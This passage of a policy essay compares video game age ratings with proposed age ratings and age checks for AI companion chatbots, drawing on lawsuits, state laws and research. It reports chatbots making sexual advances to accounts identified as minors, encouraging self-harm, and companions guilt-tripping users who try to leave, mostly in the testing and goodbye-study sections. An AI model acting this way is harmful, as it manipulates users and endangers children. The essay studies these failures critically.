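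Something specific to games must have mattered. The music label gave no age, which makes it harder for a clerk to enforce, but R-rated DVDs had much the same age limit as M-rated games. Lawmakers' attention may have helped, since many of their bills were about games. The close cooperation between the ESRB and the shops may also have helped.

The data cannot separate these causes further. The rate fell most between 2003 and 2008, from 69 to 20 percent, but in the same years players found the hidden sex scene in San Andreas, legislators proposed bans, the FTC kept testing and chains tightened their policies. There were only eight surveys, and every group of game shops faced both the threat and the checks, which left none for comparison. The FTC could at least have measured the effect of publicity by publicly naming randomly chosen chains and warning the rest privately.

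Private companies achieved most of this improvement without a binding law, which is a fair point in favor of self-regulation. However, they did so while a federal agency tested them and legislators threatened them. They did worse in the early years, when the code and labels were the same but there was less testing and fewer threats.

### Missing labels for loot boxes

A later promise was to label games with loot boxes, the paid random items that critics compare to gambling. In April 2020 the ESRB and its European counterpart, PEGI, announced the label "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". IARC, the shared questionnaire system for app stores, also adopted it.

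Leon Xiao, a researcher in video game law, checked whether games had the labels they should. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) first compared the ESRB's labels with PEGI's. The two used practically identical definitions, so a game labeled by one should have been labeled by the other too. Of the games that at least one had labeled, 60.6 percent lacked the other's label. A method Xiao considered fairer gave 16.1 percent.

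Most of the mismatches arose because the ESRB would not add the label to games it had rated before the rule, whereas PEGI had relabeled many older games. Xiao found only five cases in which a rating body was at fault for missing a loot box, and the bodies admitted fault in two. Xiao concluded that buyers could generally rely on both bodies' labels for newly released console and computer games.

The results for phones were much worse. On Google Play, 71 percent of popular games with loot boxes had no label. Xiao called these games non-compliant, but many of their developers may not have broken any rule, because IARC required the label only for games submitted for rating after February 2022. Popular mobile games can earn money for years after release, so an exemption for older games covers much of what children play. The rating bodies that wrote the exemption were at least as much at fault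 as the developers.

Xiao reports that the ESRB and IARC refused to change their policies on older games, while PEGI admitted that it had not yet worked out how to enforce labels in the huge mobile market. Xiao argues that governments should not treat the labels as a reason to leave loot boxes unregulated. Even labels in the right place may not help much. Xiao cites experiments by Garrett and colleagues, which found that such labels did not adequately warn buyers of the risks.

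Xiao and colleagues had earlier studied another rule, Apple's requirement that games in its app store disclose the odds of winning each item in a loot box. Among the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain, only 64 percent of those with loot boxes complied. In mainland China, where the law requires disclosure, the figure was 95.6 percent.

The comparison suggests that a legal duty works better than a store's own rule, although China differs from Britain in many other ways, including how companies expect officials to react. But a law alone may not be enough. Belgian regulators treat paid loot boxes as illegal gambling, and Xiao notes that companies have complied poorly there too.

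## Who could enforce an age rating on a chatbot?

Around April 2023, a 15-year-old boy in Texas downloaded Character.AI. His parents had banned social media at home, limited his screen time and used Apple's parental controls to keep out apps with an age rating higher than 12+. Character.AI's own rating in the store was 12+, so the controls let it through, and nobody asked his parents for permission.

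This is his mother's account in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), which calls the boy J.F. She alleges that within months he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to cut himself after a chatbot described doing the same. She discovered the app only that November. She later testified to the Senate as Jane Doe, and she said in her statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) that it had happened "despite our careful parenting". Character.AI and Google settled with the families in January 2026, so no court has tested her allegations.

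Whatever caused J.F.'s decline, the block failed even though J.F.'s parents had turned on the parental controls and, by their account, the software worked as designed. Critics of parental controls usually worry about parents who never turn them on. The software enforced age ratings as a shop clerk does when refusing to sell a game to a child, and more consistently than a clerk would, but its protection still depended on the accuracy of the app's rating.

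### Who sets an app's rating

On an iPhone, Apple has two roles that separate companies had in the game industry. It decides which apps may appear in its store, as a console maker did for games, and it controls who can download them, as a shop did. It also runs the rating system, which assigns each app an age based on the developer's answers to a questionnaire.

Google's store relies on the IARC questionnaire and displays the resulting ESRB rating in the United States. So ESRB labels already appear beside chatbot apps, although nobody at the ESRB has to try the chatbot first.

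Character.AI was listed as 12+ until July 2024, according to the complaint, and then as 17+. In 2025 Apple replaced those two tiers with 13+, 16+ and 18+ and gave developers a longer questionnaire. Parents can now allow an app for a 16-year-old and still block it for a 13-year-old. Apple and Google have also built tools that let apps request a user's age range. These changes are improvements, but a rating that starts from the developer's own answers can still be wrong in the way J.F.'s mother describes.

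A complaint to the FTC argues that Apple should be held responsible for wrong age ratings on apps. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Complaint to the FTC Alleging Apple Misled Parents* explains that the complaint treats Apple as more than a neutral distributor because it controls the rating system. The complaint relies on an appeals court decision that held retailers liable for repeating a manufacturer's false claims, even if they did not know the claims were false. If the FTC accepted the argument, Apple would have a strong reason to check what developers told it. A shop that sold *San Andreas* with the wrong label in 2004 had no such reason, because the rating was understood to be the ESRB's responsibility.

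*Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a paper for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, points out a second gap. App store controls work only on an account that a parent has linked to their own, so a child who opens another account can use the app without the parent knowing. Burtell and Thayer want app stores to verify users' ages and pass them on to apps, so that the operator knows when a user is a minor, whatever the app's rating.

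A 2025 Texas law requires age verification, parental consent and the display of age ratings, according to a federal appeals court order in the *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026). A trade group whose members include Apple and Google sued, objecting among other things that the law forces developers to rate their own apps (Bloomberg Government's *Texas Phone App Age Restrictions Face Federal Challenges*, 2025). A district court blocked the law, and by June 2026 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court.

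### California's age signals

California chose a lighter system. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires phones and computers to send apps an age signal, a message giving the user's age bracket. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in September 2026.

Suppose a mother sets up a new phone for her 14-year-old son. The company that provides the phone's operating system, such as Apple or Google, must ask her for his age or date of birth. When he downloads and opens a chatbot app, its developer must request a signal that gives only his age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing that he is 13 to 15, even if the developer ignores the signal. The same applies when he logs in to the developer's website from that phone.

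The attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. Companies that make a good-faith effort to comply are not liable if the signal is wrong.

The age entered on a device will often be wrong or missing, because the law does not require anyone to check it. The law relies on an adult to set up the device, but a teenager who sets up his own phone can claim to be 30. For devices set up before 2027, the operating system company only has to offer a way to enter an age by July 2027. Many teenagers already own a phone, and their parents may never see the new setting or may ignore it.

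The age brackets in California's signals match Apple's new tiers exactly, since both divide users at 13, 16 and 18. The ESRB's M rating starts at 17, so a signal that a user is 16 or 17 would not show whether that user was old enough. A board that wanted to use California's signals would do better to copy Apple's ages than the ESRB's.

An age signal is also useful only if there is a rule about how to treat the user. If this system had existed in 2023, Character.AI could have learned from it that J.F. was between 13 and 15. But the service was open to 13-year-olds, and the complaint alleges that it did not distinguish between minors and adults at the time.

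In California, Adam's Law requires operators of AI companions either to determine each user's age, starting with the device signal, or to give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that chooses the second option cannot lift the limits on memory, notifications and time unless it actually knows that the user is an adult. A company that sells companions to adults is unlikely to want to cut off paying customers after two hours a day, so it will probably choose to determine ages. The operator of a homework helper with no romantic features might find it easier to treat everyone as a child.

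### When users state their own age

When someone opens a chatbot in a web browser, the operator may not receive any signal of the person's age. In that case, Eichen and Leong explain, Adam's Law uses the standard from California's 2024 social media law, which requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor. The state attorney general's rules under that law will decide what counts as reasonable.

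Most companion apps have relied on users to state their own age. The proposed rules would not allow this, because minors can easily lie, according to the California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Terms of service that exclude minors are not enough either, nor are payment methods that minors can get. An operator that scans faces must take reasonable steps to stop a teenager from fooling the scan with a photograph of someone older. If a check is inconclusive, the operator may not assume that the user is an adult. The operator must also give users it wrongly classes as minors a way to appeal.

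The attorney general proposed these rules in May 2026 and may not be able to adopt them by the January 1, 2027 deadline. After the 45-day comment period, officials still had to review the public comments, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has 30 working days to examine the final version.

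The two California standards treat the same false birth year differently. If a 15-year-old types it into a chatbot's website, the operator cannot rely on it. If he enters it when setting up his phone, the phone sends an adult signal, which the proposed rules let the operator treat as actual knowledge that he is an adult. This makes some sense because parents often set up a child's first phone, and a child has less reason to lie before knowing which apps will ask. But when a teenager sets up his own phone, the signal is still based on an age that nobody has checked.

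The operator may not ignore "clear and convincing" information that the signal is wrong. Colorado's draft rules rely much more heavily on such information. The state's Chatbot Safety Act, which the governor signed on May 29, 2026, requires operators of conversational AI services to estimate users' ages (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). Unlike Adam's Law, the act covers more than companions. Operators' main duties start on January 1, 2027 (FPF).

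Colorado's attorney general filed draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require operators to use device signals and forbid them to willfully disregard other reliable evidence of a user's age. Operators would have to revise their age estimates as new evidence came in, including from the conversations themselves. The draft's examples include a user who keeps talking about high school or who is consistently the child in the family arguments he describes. A sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult's birth date would also count against the operator.

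This approach uses the signs of age that build up in conversation. A shop clerk sees a customer for a minute, but a teenager may talk to a companion about algebra tests and curfews for months. Researchers had already found that chatbots could estimate a user's age but did nothing when they identified a child. Colorado's rules would make it much harder for an operator to claim that it did not know a user was a minor, but they would also require it to keep looking for signs of age in very private conversations.

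### How many users a check gets wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, of whom 200,000 are minors, and its age check misclassifies 5 percent of minors and 5 percent of adults. The check will let 10,000 minors through as adults and treat 40,000 adults as minors. Even though it is right 95 percent of the time, about one in six of the 230,000 people it classes as minors will be adults.

When a service has few young users, adults make up a larger share of the people classed as minors. If only 20,000 of the million users are minors, the same check misses 1,000 of them and misclassifies 49,000 adults, so nearly three quarters of the people it classes as minors are adults. An operator of a companion for adults would have to deal with many annoyed customers to find relatively few children.

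A single error rate also doesn't show which users are misjudged. Software that estimates age from a face makes most of its mistakes near the cutoff, so it will rarely mistake a 10-year-old for an adult but will often misjudge a 17-year-old. An operator can reduce that risk by admitting only people who look several years older than 18. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical estimator whose guesses follow a bell curve around the true age, with a standard deviation of three years.

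| A user passes as an adult if the estimate is at least | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 9% |
| 21 | 9% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 84% |

So a company can advertise almost any success rate with minors if it is willing to turn away enough young adults, which makes published figures hard to interpret. Ambrose's report for ITIF gives Yoti, a major age estimation service, a positive rate of 99.3 percent for people aged 13 to 17. If that means Yoti correctly classes 99.3 percent of them as minors, it would miss 1,400 of the 200,000 minors in the first example instead of 10,000. But the report gives neither the cutoff age nor the share of adults whom Yoti wrongly classes as minors. Ambrose adds that accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth.

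The Yoti figure also concerns face scans, and some operators start with other evidence. OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its user is active. It asks for a selfie only if an adult wants to leave the restricted version. A teenager who is active at the same hours as adults might be classed as an adult and never be asked for a selfie.

California and Colorado both plan to require evidence that age-checking methods work, but neither draft sets a minimum accuracy. California's proposed rules would make operators publish how well their methods identify minors. Colorado would expect accuracy in line with industry standards. A useful accuracy report would give the cutoff and how often the method mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors, preferably with separate results for 16- and 17-year-olds.

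### Ways around the device

Web browsers are the largest gap in any system based on app stores. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser without downloading an app, so neither the App Store's rating nor a parent's limit on downloads applies. Personal computer games were similarly outside the console makers' control in 1994. California's law applies to an operator's website through the user's account, but a teenager who signs up on a school computer may never connect that account to his own phone.

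Children also share devices. In the same lawsuit as J.F., another mother sued on behalf of her 11-year-old daughter, B.R. The girl was nine when an older child showed her Character.AI at a youth group, according to Burtell and Thayer. A signal from the older child's phone would have given that child's age. California's law explicitly excuses companies when someone other than the main user uses a device, which is reasonable because the signal cannot show who is using it. Colorado's method would be more likely to detect that a different person was typing.

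Users can also download some models and run them on a home computer. No operator is involved after that, so nobody can receive an age signal or act on it. California also exempts operating systems that people may freely copy and modify. Running a model at home takes some skill and a good computer, so few teenagers will probably do it, but the models are improving.

Users' reactions to age checks on pornographic sites suggest how they might react to checks on chatbots. After Louisiana and other states required these checks, some users hid their location with a VPN, which routes traffic through another place, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). Others moved to sites that ignored the law, and British users did the same in the first month of the United Kingdom's rules. The essay warns that similar laws could push children toward the chatbots with the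 weakest safeguards. This evidence is a weak guide to what teenagers would do because it mostly concerns adults who did not want to identify themselves. But it does show that an operator's loss of traffic after an age check does not reliably indicate that people have stopped using such products.

### Privacy and the child flag

To identify minors, an operator has to check adults' ages too. Stored copies of identity documents attract thieves, and a 2025 breach exposed those of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites that breach as an example of the security risks behind the move away from age checks by individual sites. California's signal gives an operator the user's age bracket without revealing their birth date.

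The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wants regulators to accept some loss of accuracy in return for more privacy. Its *SB 976 Hearing Comment* (2025) recommends checking a user's age only when the user reaches a restricted feature. It also favors zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way for people to prove that they are over 18 without revealing anything else. Under this approach, an adult could ask a chatbot for a recipe without an age check and would have to prove their age only if they wanted a simulated romantic partner. That seems sensible for a general assistant, but an app that offers little except companionship would have to check nearly everyone at the start.

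EFF objects even to California's age signals. It considers the law unconstitutional because it expects the age brackets to keep young people from lawful speech. Legislators did drop a proposed extension of the system that EFF thought would threaten ordinary web browsing. Dropping it was better for privacy but left the gap in browser coverage.

ITIF's proposed "child flag" would collect less information than any of these systems. Congress would require operating systems to offer an optional setting that parents could turn on during device setup or later. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user was underage. Those with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the user from that content. Adults would not have to do anything. Because websites would have to check too, the flag could close part of the browser gap.

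J.F.'s parents would surely have turned the flag on. If the law had also restricted companions for minors, the flag would have protected their son even though the App Store rating was wrong. But apps would treat a child as an adult if the parents never opened the settings. California at least requires an answer about the user's age when someone sets up a new device. The flag ITIF describes is also too crude for a rating scale because it signals only that a user is underage, so a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old would be in the same group. Congress could fix that by letting parents choose one of California's four age brackets.

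### What an industry body could require of its members

A rating board for AI companions could do a lot to enforce age ratings through its membership contracts. It could require every member to request age signals wherever devices send them, even in states that don't require it by law, and to apply the same rules on its website as in its app. Members could also agree to give users of unknown age the version meant for minors, to act when a conversation makes it obvious that the user is a child, and to publish how often their age checks mistake minors for adults and adults for minors.

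The board could check compliance much as the FTC tested shops, by having testers pose as teenagers and seeing which services let them in. It could also compare members' answers to Apple's and Google's questionnaires with its own test results. Someone making that comparison in 2023 might have questioned the app's 12+ rating before J.F. downloaded it. Members that broke the rules could face fines or lose their rating, as publishers do at the ESRB.

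Losing a rating would hurt a chatbot company only if the rating was valuable. Apple and Google could make it valuable by refusing unrated companion apps, as the console makers refused unrated games. Both have the technical means to reject an app without a current rating from the board. Nintendo and Sega enforced ratings on their competitors while publishing games themselves, so Google could do the same even though it sells its own chatbot.

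AI companies could break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to keep companies outside the rating system off the market. Even the antitrust exemption in Lieberman's 1994 bill did not cover boycotts. An app store that set its own listing condition would probably face less legal risk, though it might still have to defend the policy in court.

Even with both app stores' support, the board would have no power over a company that served teenagers only through a website, or over a model that a teenager ran at home. It also could not force Apple or Google to change how phones collect a user's age, or make parents enter the correct age.

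## How the harms and the evidence differ

An app store can block a 14-year-old from using an AI companion only if someone has judged it unsuitable for that age. That judgment should depend on how companions affect teenagers, which researchers have studied for only a few years. Psychologists have studied violent video games for about four decades, and their research has not supported much of what politicians feared in 1993.

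### Violent games and aggression

In 1993, critics claimed that video games teach children to be violent because the player commits the violence instead of just watching it. Psychologists later tested a similar idea, the general aggression model. According to the model, repeated exposure to violent media makes aggressive thoughts come to mind more easily, which makes aggressive behavior more likely.

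Many surveys seemed to confirm it. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, cite a pooled estimate from 37 studies with about 29,000 participants. The correlation between violent play and self-reported aggression was 0.21. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, here about 4 percent.)

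Critics of this research objected that aggressive teenagers may simply prefer violent games. Many surveys also asked the same teenager to rate both the violence of a game and their own aggression, so teenagers who exaggerated both would create a correlation. In laboratory experiments, researchers had scored the most common test of aggression in more than 155 ways. A researcher who can choose the scoring method after seeing the data has a good chance of finding an effect that isn't there.

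Przybylski and Weinstein designed their study to avoid these problems. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, along with a parent or other carer for each. They fixed their measures and analysis in advance. The teenagers named the games they had played most in the past month and said how long they played. A coder who did not know the purpose of the study checked whether PEGI had labeled each game as violent. The carers reported on the teenagers' fights, bullying and other bad behavior.

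After adjustments, the correlation between playing violent games and aggressive behavior was 0.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.10. Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were, which is debatable because it could have hidden part of the effect if games had made them more aggressive. But the unadjusted correlation was only about 0.08, so any hidden effect was probably small.

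That survey covered a single month, so it could not rule out an effect that builds up over years. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples of young people followed over time, about 21,000 in all. The average correlation was 0.059, and it was slightly lower in studies with longer follow-ups. In the studies with the best methods, it was 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

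Drummond and colleagues decided beforehand to treat any correlation below 0.10 as too small to matter. One reviewer of their paper argued for a cutoff of about 0.04. An earlier team had found a correlation of 0.078 in much the same literature and considered it meaningful. By 2020, the two sides had similar estimates of the average effect and disagreed mainly about whether it was real and important.

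The American Psychological Association (APA) takes a position between them. It still affirms a "small, reliable association" between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*. But in March 2020 it updated its statement because politicians and journalists had misread it. McAloon (2020), in *APA*, quotes the new wording: "Attributing violence to violent video gaming is not scientifically sound". NYU Stern's *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) accepts the APA's claim that there is too little evidence of a causal link to violent behavior, but warns that such statements can confuse the public; a lack of evidence for a link to violent crime does not rule one out.

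The ESRB did not need to settle whether gore makes children aggressive, because parents who dislike gore can use a label that warns of it either way. A label saying that a companion offers romantic role-play would be useful in the same way. Choosing a minimum age for that role-play is harder without evidence of harm.

### Chat logs from individual cases

The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine based their lawsuits partly on months of conversations with chatbots. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes the transcripts in the well-known suicide cases as intimate and highly affirming, with chatbots sometimes agreeing with the teenager's negative thoughts.

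Chat logs from AI companions are better evidence than anyone had against Mortal Kombat. If a teenager who played the game attacked someone, its publisher could point out that millions of others had seen the same fights and hurt nobody. An AI company can't give quite the same answer, because its chatbot wrote the logged messages to that particular teenager, sometimes about the act that followed.

A chat log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because he is already suicidal, and lawsuits concern the conversations that ended worst. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on teenagers in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* and concluded that it does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behavior. They still wanted monitoring and safeguards, especially for teenagers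 with depression or anxiety. That is reasonable, because a log of a chatbot ignoring a suicidal message shows a failed safeguard even if nobody can prove that a better reply would have saved a life.

### The 50-hour test of Character.AI

Tests with accounts posing as children show how a chatbot responds to a user identified as a minor. The advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative ran the best-known of these tests, reported in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). Adult testers played five invented children aged 12 to 15 and talked to 50 Character.AI chatbots for about 50 hours. They registered the accounts as belonging to minors and stated the child's age within the first five minutes of each conversation. They counted 669 harmful replies, or about one every four and a half minutes.

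| Type of harm | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters simulated sexual acts with a child's account |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to be human, or to feel abandoned when the child was away |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character suggested robbing people at knifepoint |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A character told a child to stop taking prescribed medication |
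| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist ideas |

The total of 669 harmful replies does not measure how often an ordinary 13-year-old would have met such content. The testers counted every harmful reply separately, so one long sexual role-play could add dozens. After a 15-minute trial with each chatbot, they dropped 24 that offered few ideas or questions of their own and spent most of the remaining time with the other 26. These may have been the most likely to give harmful replies, although children would probably prefer them too. The testers also raised sensitive topics in some conversations.

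ParentsTogether Action's results do show that Character.AI's safeguards for minors failed badly in 2025. The company knew the age on the account, and the child repeated it in the chat, but adult characters still made sexual advances. That is unacceptable even if the counts are flawed. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors about two months after the results were published.

In another study, which Nagata and colleagues cite, 90 percent of the companions and emotional support chatbots tested went along with a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw and talk only to AI.

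The research on games is a reason not to infer too much from tests of content. Haninger and Thompson saw violence in nearly all the Teen-rated games they played, and later studies found little or no effect of violent games on aggression, so children can evidently see a lot of alarming content without it changing how they behave. But an adult character grooming a 12-year-old is objectionable in itself, so a rating board could refuse to approve the product without waiting for research on the effects.

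### What teenagers report

In one of the largest surveys on the subject, 47.1 percent of 3,466 American teenagers reported at least one harm from a chatbot, according to Nagata and colleagues. Of the teenagers surveyed, 14.7 percent said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0 percent said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported these experiences more often than older ones.

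If these figures are even roughly right, the lawsuits describe a common problem, but the figures could be much too high. Przybylski and Weinstein warn that some young people give extreme answers to surveys for fun, and teenagers may disagree about what counts as encouragement. Carers can help correct for this in research on fights and bullying, but few of them know what a chatbot told their child. Researchers could check the answers against chat logs if teenagers agreed to share them.

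Surveys of well-being have a different weakness, which is that they can leave cause and effect unclear. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall, while those who used them for companionship had lower well-being. People with few offline friends were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship. The companions may have made these users unhappy, or the users may have been unhappy already. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first, and *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same objection to many studies of dependence on chatbots.

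Kim and colleagues studied which children like the features that worry regulators. They showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations about a group project in which classmates ignored a student's ideas. In one, the chatbot used a "relational" style, telling the student that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. Among children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67 percent preferred the relational chatbot and 14 percent the plainer one.

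The children who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. The gaps were about 0.5 and 0.6 of a standard deviation in the general population. This supports Gaia Bernstein's worry that companions appeal most to the teenagers who need human contact most. But the children only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show how using the chatbots would affect them.

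The results also bear on New York's ban on chatbots that claim feelings. Kim and colleagues conclude that children found both chatbots similarly helpful, which would mean that children lose little if the affection is removed. That conclusion is uncertain, because the relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness on a five-point scale and the plainer one 3.88. This gap is larger than the one for trust, which the researchers did count as a real difference, though their statistical models adjusted the two comparisons differently. A larger study might well find that children consider a warm chatbot more helpful.

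### How companions respond to a goodbye

A convenient way to test a companion app for manipulation is to say goodbye and see how it responds. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps this way. A language model played the user, and after four exchanges it said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers ran 200 of these conversations per app and checked whether the companion tried to keep the user there, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at a secret.

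| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4 percent. Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so companion apps can evidently let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After an ordinary farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 further messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. A companion that pretended to grab the user by the arm kept people for about a minute. People stayed out of curiosity,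 anger or politeness, but enjoyment did not explain it. Three quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply said again that they wanted to leave.

Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence of cause and effect. But the effect was an extra minute or so with a chatbot, among adults who had just started using it. Nobody measured whether the tactic made a teenager lonelier or more dependent over several months.

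This kind of test would suit a rating board unusually well because it is inexpensive to run, it gives a number that parents can compare, and the differences between apps are far too large to be due to chance. A board could let the result affect a companion's age rating, much as PEGI does with games that penalize players for staying away.

### Trials and follow-up studies

Controlled trials are the best way to show whether chatbots change how people feel, but the published ones mostly involve adults. In the largest one discussed here, a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults, with an average age of about 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of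 their choice.

People who used ChatGPT longer each day ended the trial lonelier, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot. Arguments for time limits are most likely to cite these results. However, the researchers did not assign the hours of use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to chat more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the drop.

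The randomly assigned differences were small and mixed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than free choice did. Use averaged a little over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. California's Adam's Law allows minors up to two hours a day by default, so the trial provides almost no evidence about use on the scale that worries legislators. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) also reports that participants received $100 for completing the study, which may have kept some chatting when they would otherwise have stopped.

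*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a better comparison group. For three weeks, participants spent at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion or playing word games. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But after one and two weeks, its users wanted social contact more than the word-game players did. This could mean the companion encouraged them to seek out other people, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

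De Freitas and colleagues report that in their earlier work, talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness, mainly because users felt heard. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that a chatbot's support may comfort lonely students but also make them more uneasy with real people, which could leave them lonelier later. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three small trials and found no significant reduction in loneliness, but the trials had only 190 participants in total and their results varied widely, so they could easily have missed a real reduction.

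Chatbots that deliver a structured course of therapy have better evidence behind them than AI companions do. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, treats the short-term effect on symptoms as fairly well supported, but only for therapy chatbots. A rating board should not let a company cite trials of those chatbots as evidence for an AI companion.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later, a longer follow-up than trials usually have. Heavy users tended to stay that way, and people who engaged more with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

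The links were weak. Each standard deviation of more intensive chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link between chatbot use and well-being of about −0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, alongside the later measures of use and well-being, so the study can't show whether companions replaced friends or whether people who had lost friends turned to companions.

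The evidence on teenagers over time mostly suggests that unhappiness comes before dependence on AI. In a large study of Chinese adolescents that Nagata and colleagues describe, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The teenagers used AI to escape their feelings and find social connection. One study can't settle the question, and this one measured dependence on AI in general, so it may have missed an effect specific to companions.

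On average, the measured effects of companions are small and sometimes favorable, much as they were for video games. But game researchers could say so with much confidence only after more than two dozen long-term studies of young people and over 100 experiments. Researchers have barely begun to study companions' effects on teenagers.

### What the differences mean for a rating

A game rater can point to the scene that led to an M rating, whereas a companion may do harm through a relationship in which no single message is objectionable. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety checks should therefore look at patterns of use over time as well as individual conversations. If they are right, a board that searched for sexual or violent replies would catch most of what ParentsTogether Action found but miss a companion that slowly replaced a teenager's friends.

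Small average effects can also hide rare but severe harms. Suppose two million teenagers use a companion, and six in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it, or about 120 in total. If the companion raised the risk by a tenth, 12 more would die each year. Researchers could easily overlook these deaths, because chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 11 (the square root of 120). A year-long trial with 1,000 teenagers would most likely have no deaths in either group, and its average loneliness scores might hardly change.

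Likewise, no survey could rule out that a game contributed to a very rare crime. But testers can directly examine how a companion responds to a suicidal user, and a board could fail a product for a dangerous response alone, even if the product were harmless for the average teenager.

Age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable. In Kim and colleagues' study, all the children were between 11 and 15, and those who preferred the relational chatbot differed from the others in their relationships and anxiety. Younger children trusted it slightly more, but age accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in trust. A rating of 16 would keep out a 15-year-old with plenty of friends and admit an isolated 17-year-old. Age still matters somewhat, since younger teenagers reported more encouragement to harm themselves. The board could add a content descriptor warning that a companion may be a poor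 choice for a lonely or anxious child, so parents could use what they know about their own child.

It is unclear how many parents would heed the rating. Among parents in the same study who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 53 percent chose the relational one for their child. A parent reading a short conversation may think a chatbot that says it cares is the safer choice.

Parents also can't preview what a companion will say to their child. A father can play a game, or watch someone else play it, and see roughly what his son will see. If he tries a companion, his conversation will differ from his son's. J.F.'s mother found out about Character.AI only after he had been using it for months. Parents therefore depend more on a rating for companions than for games, but are less able to notice when it is wrong.

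### Whether companions are addictive

Sceptics have good grounds to object to the word "addiction". The World Health Organization's list of diseases includes gaming disorder, but neither that list nor the main American psychiatric manual has an equivalent for chatbots. Studies of "AI dependence" rely mostly on questionnaires, and some of the questions are very broad. One scale that Nagata and colleagues reproduce has items on whether generative AI often influences the user's decisions and whether the user looks forward to using it. A student who likes ChatGPT and relies on it for homework could score fairly high without any sign of illness.

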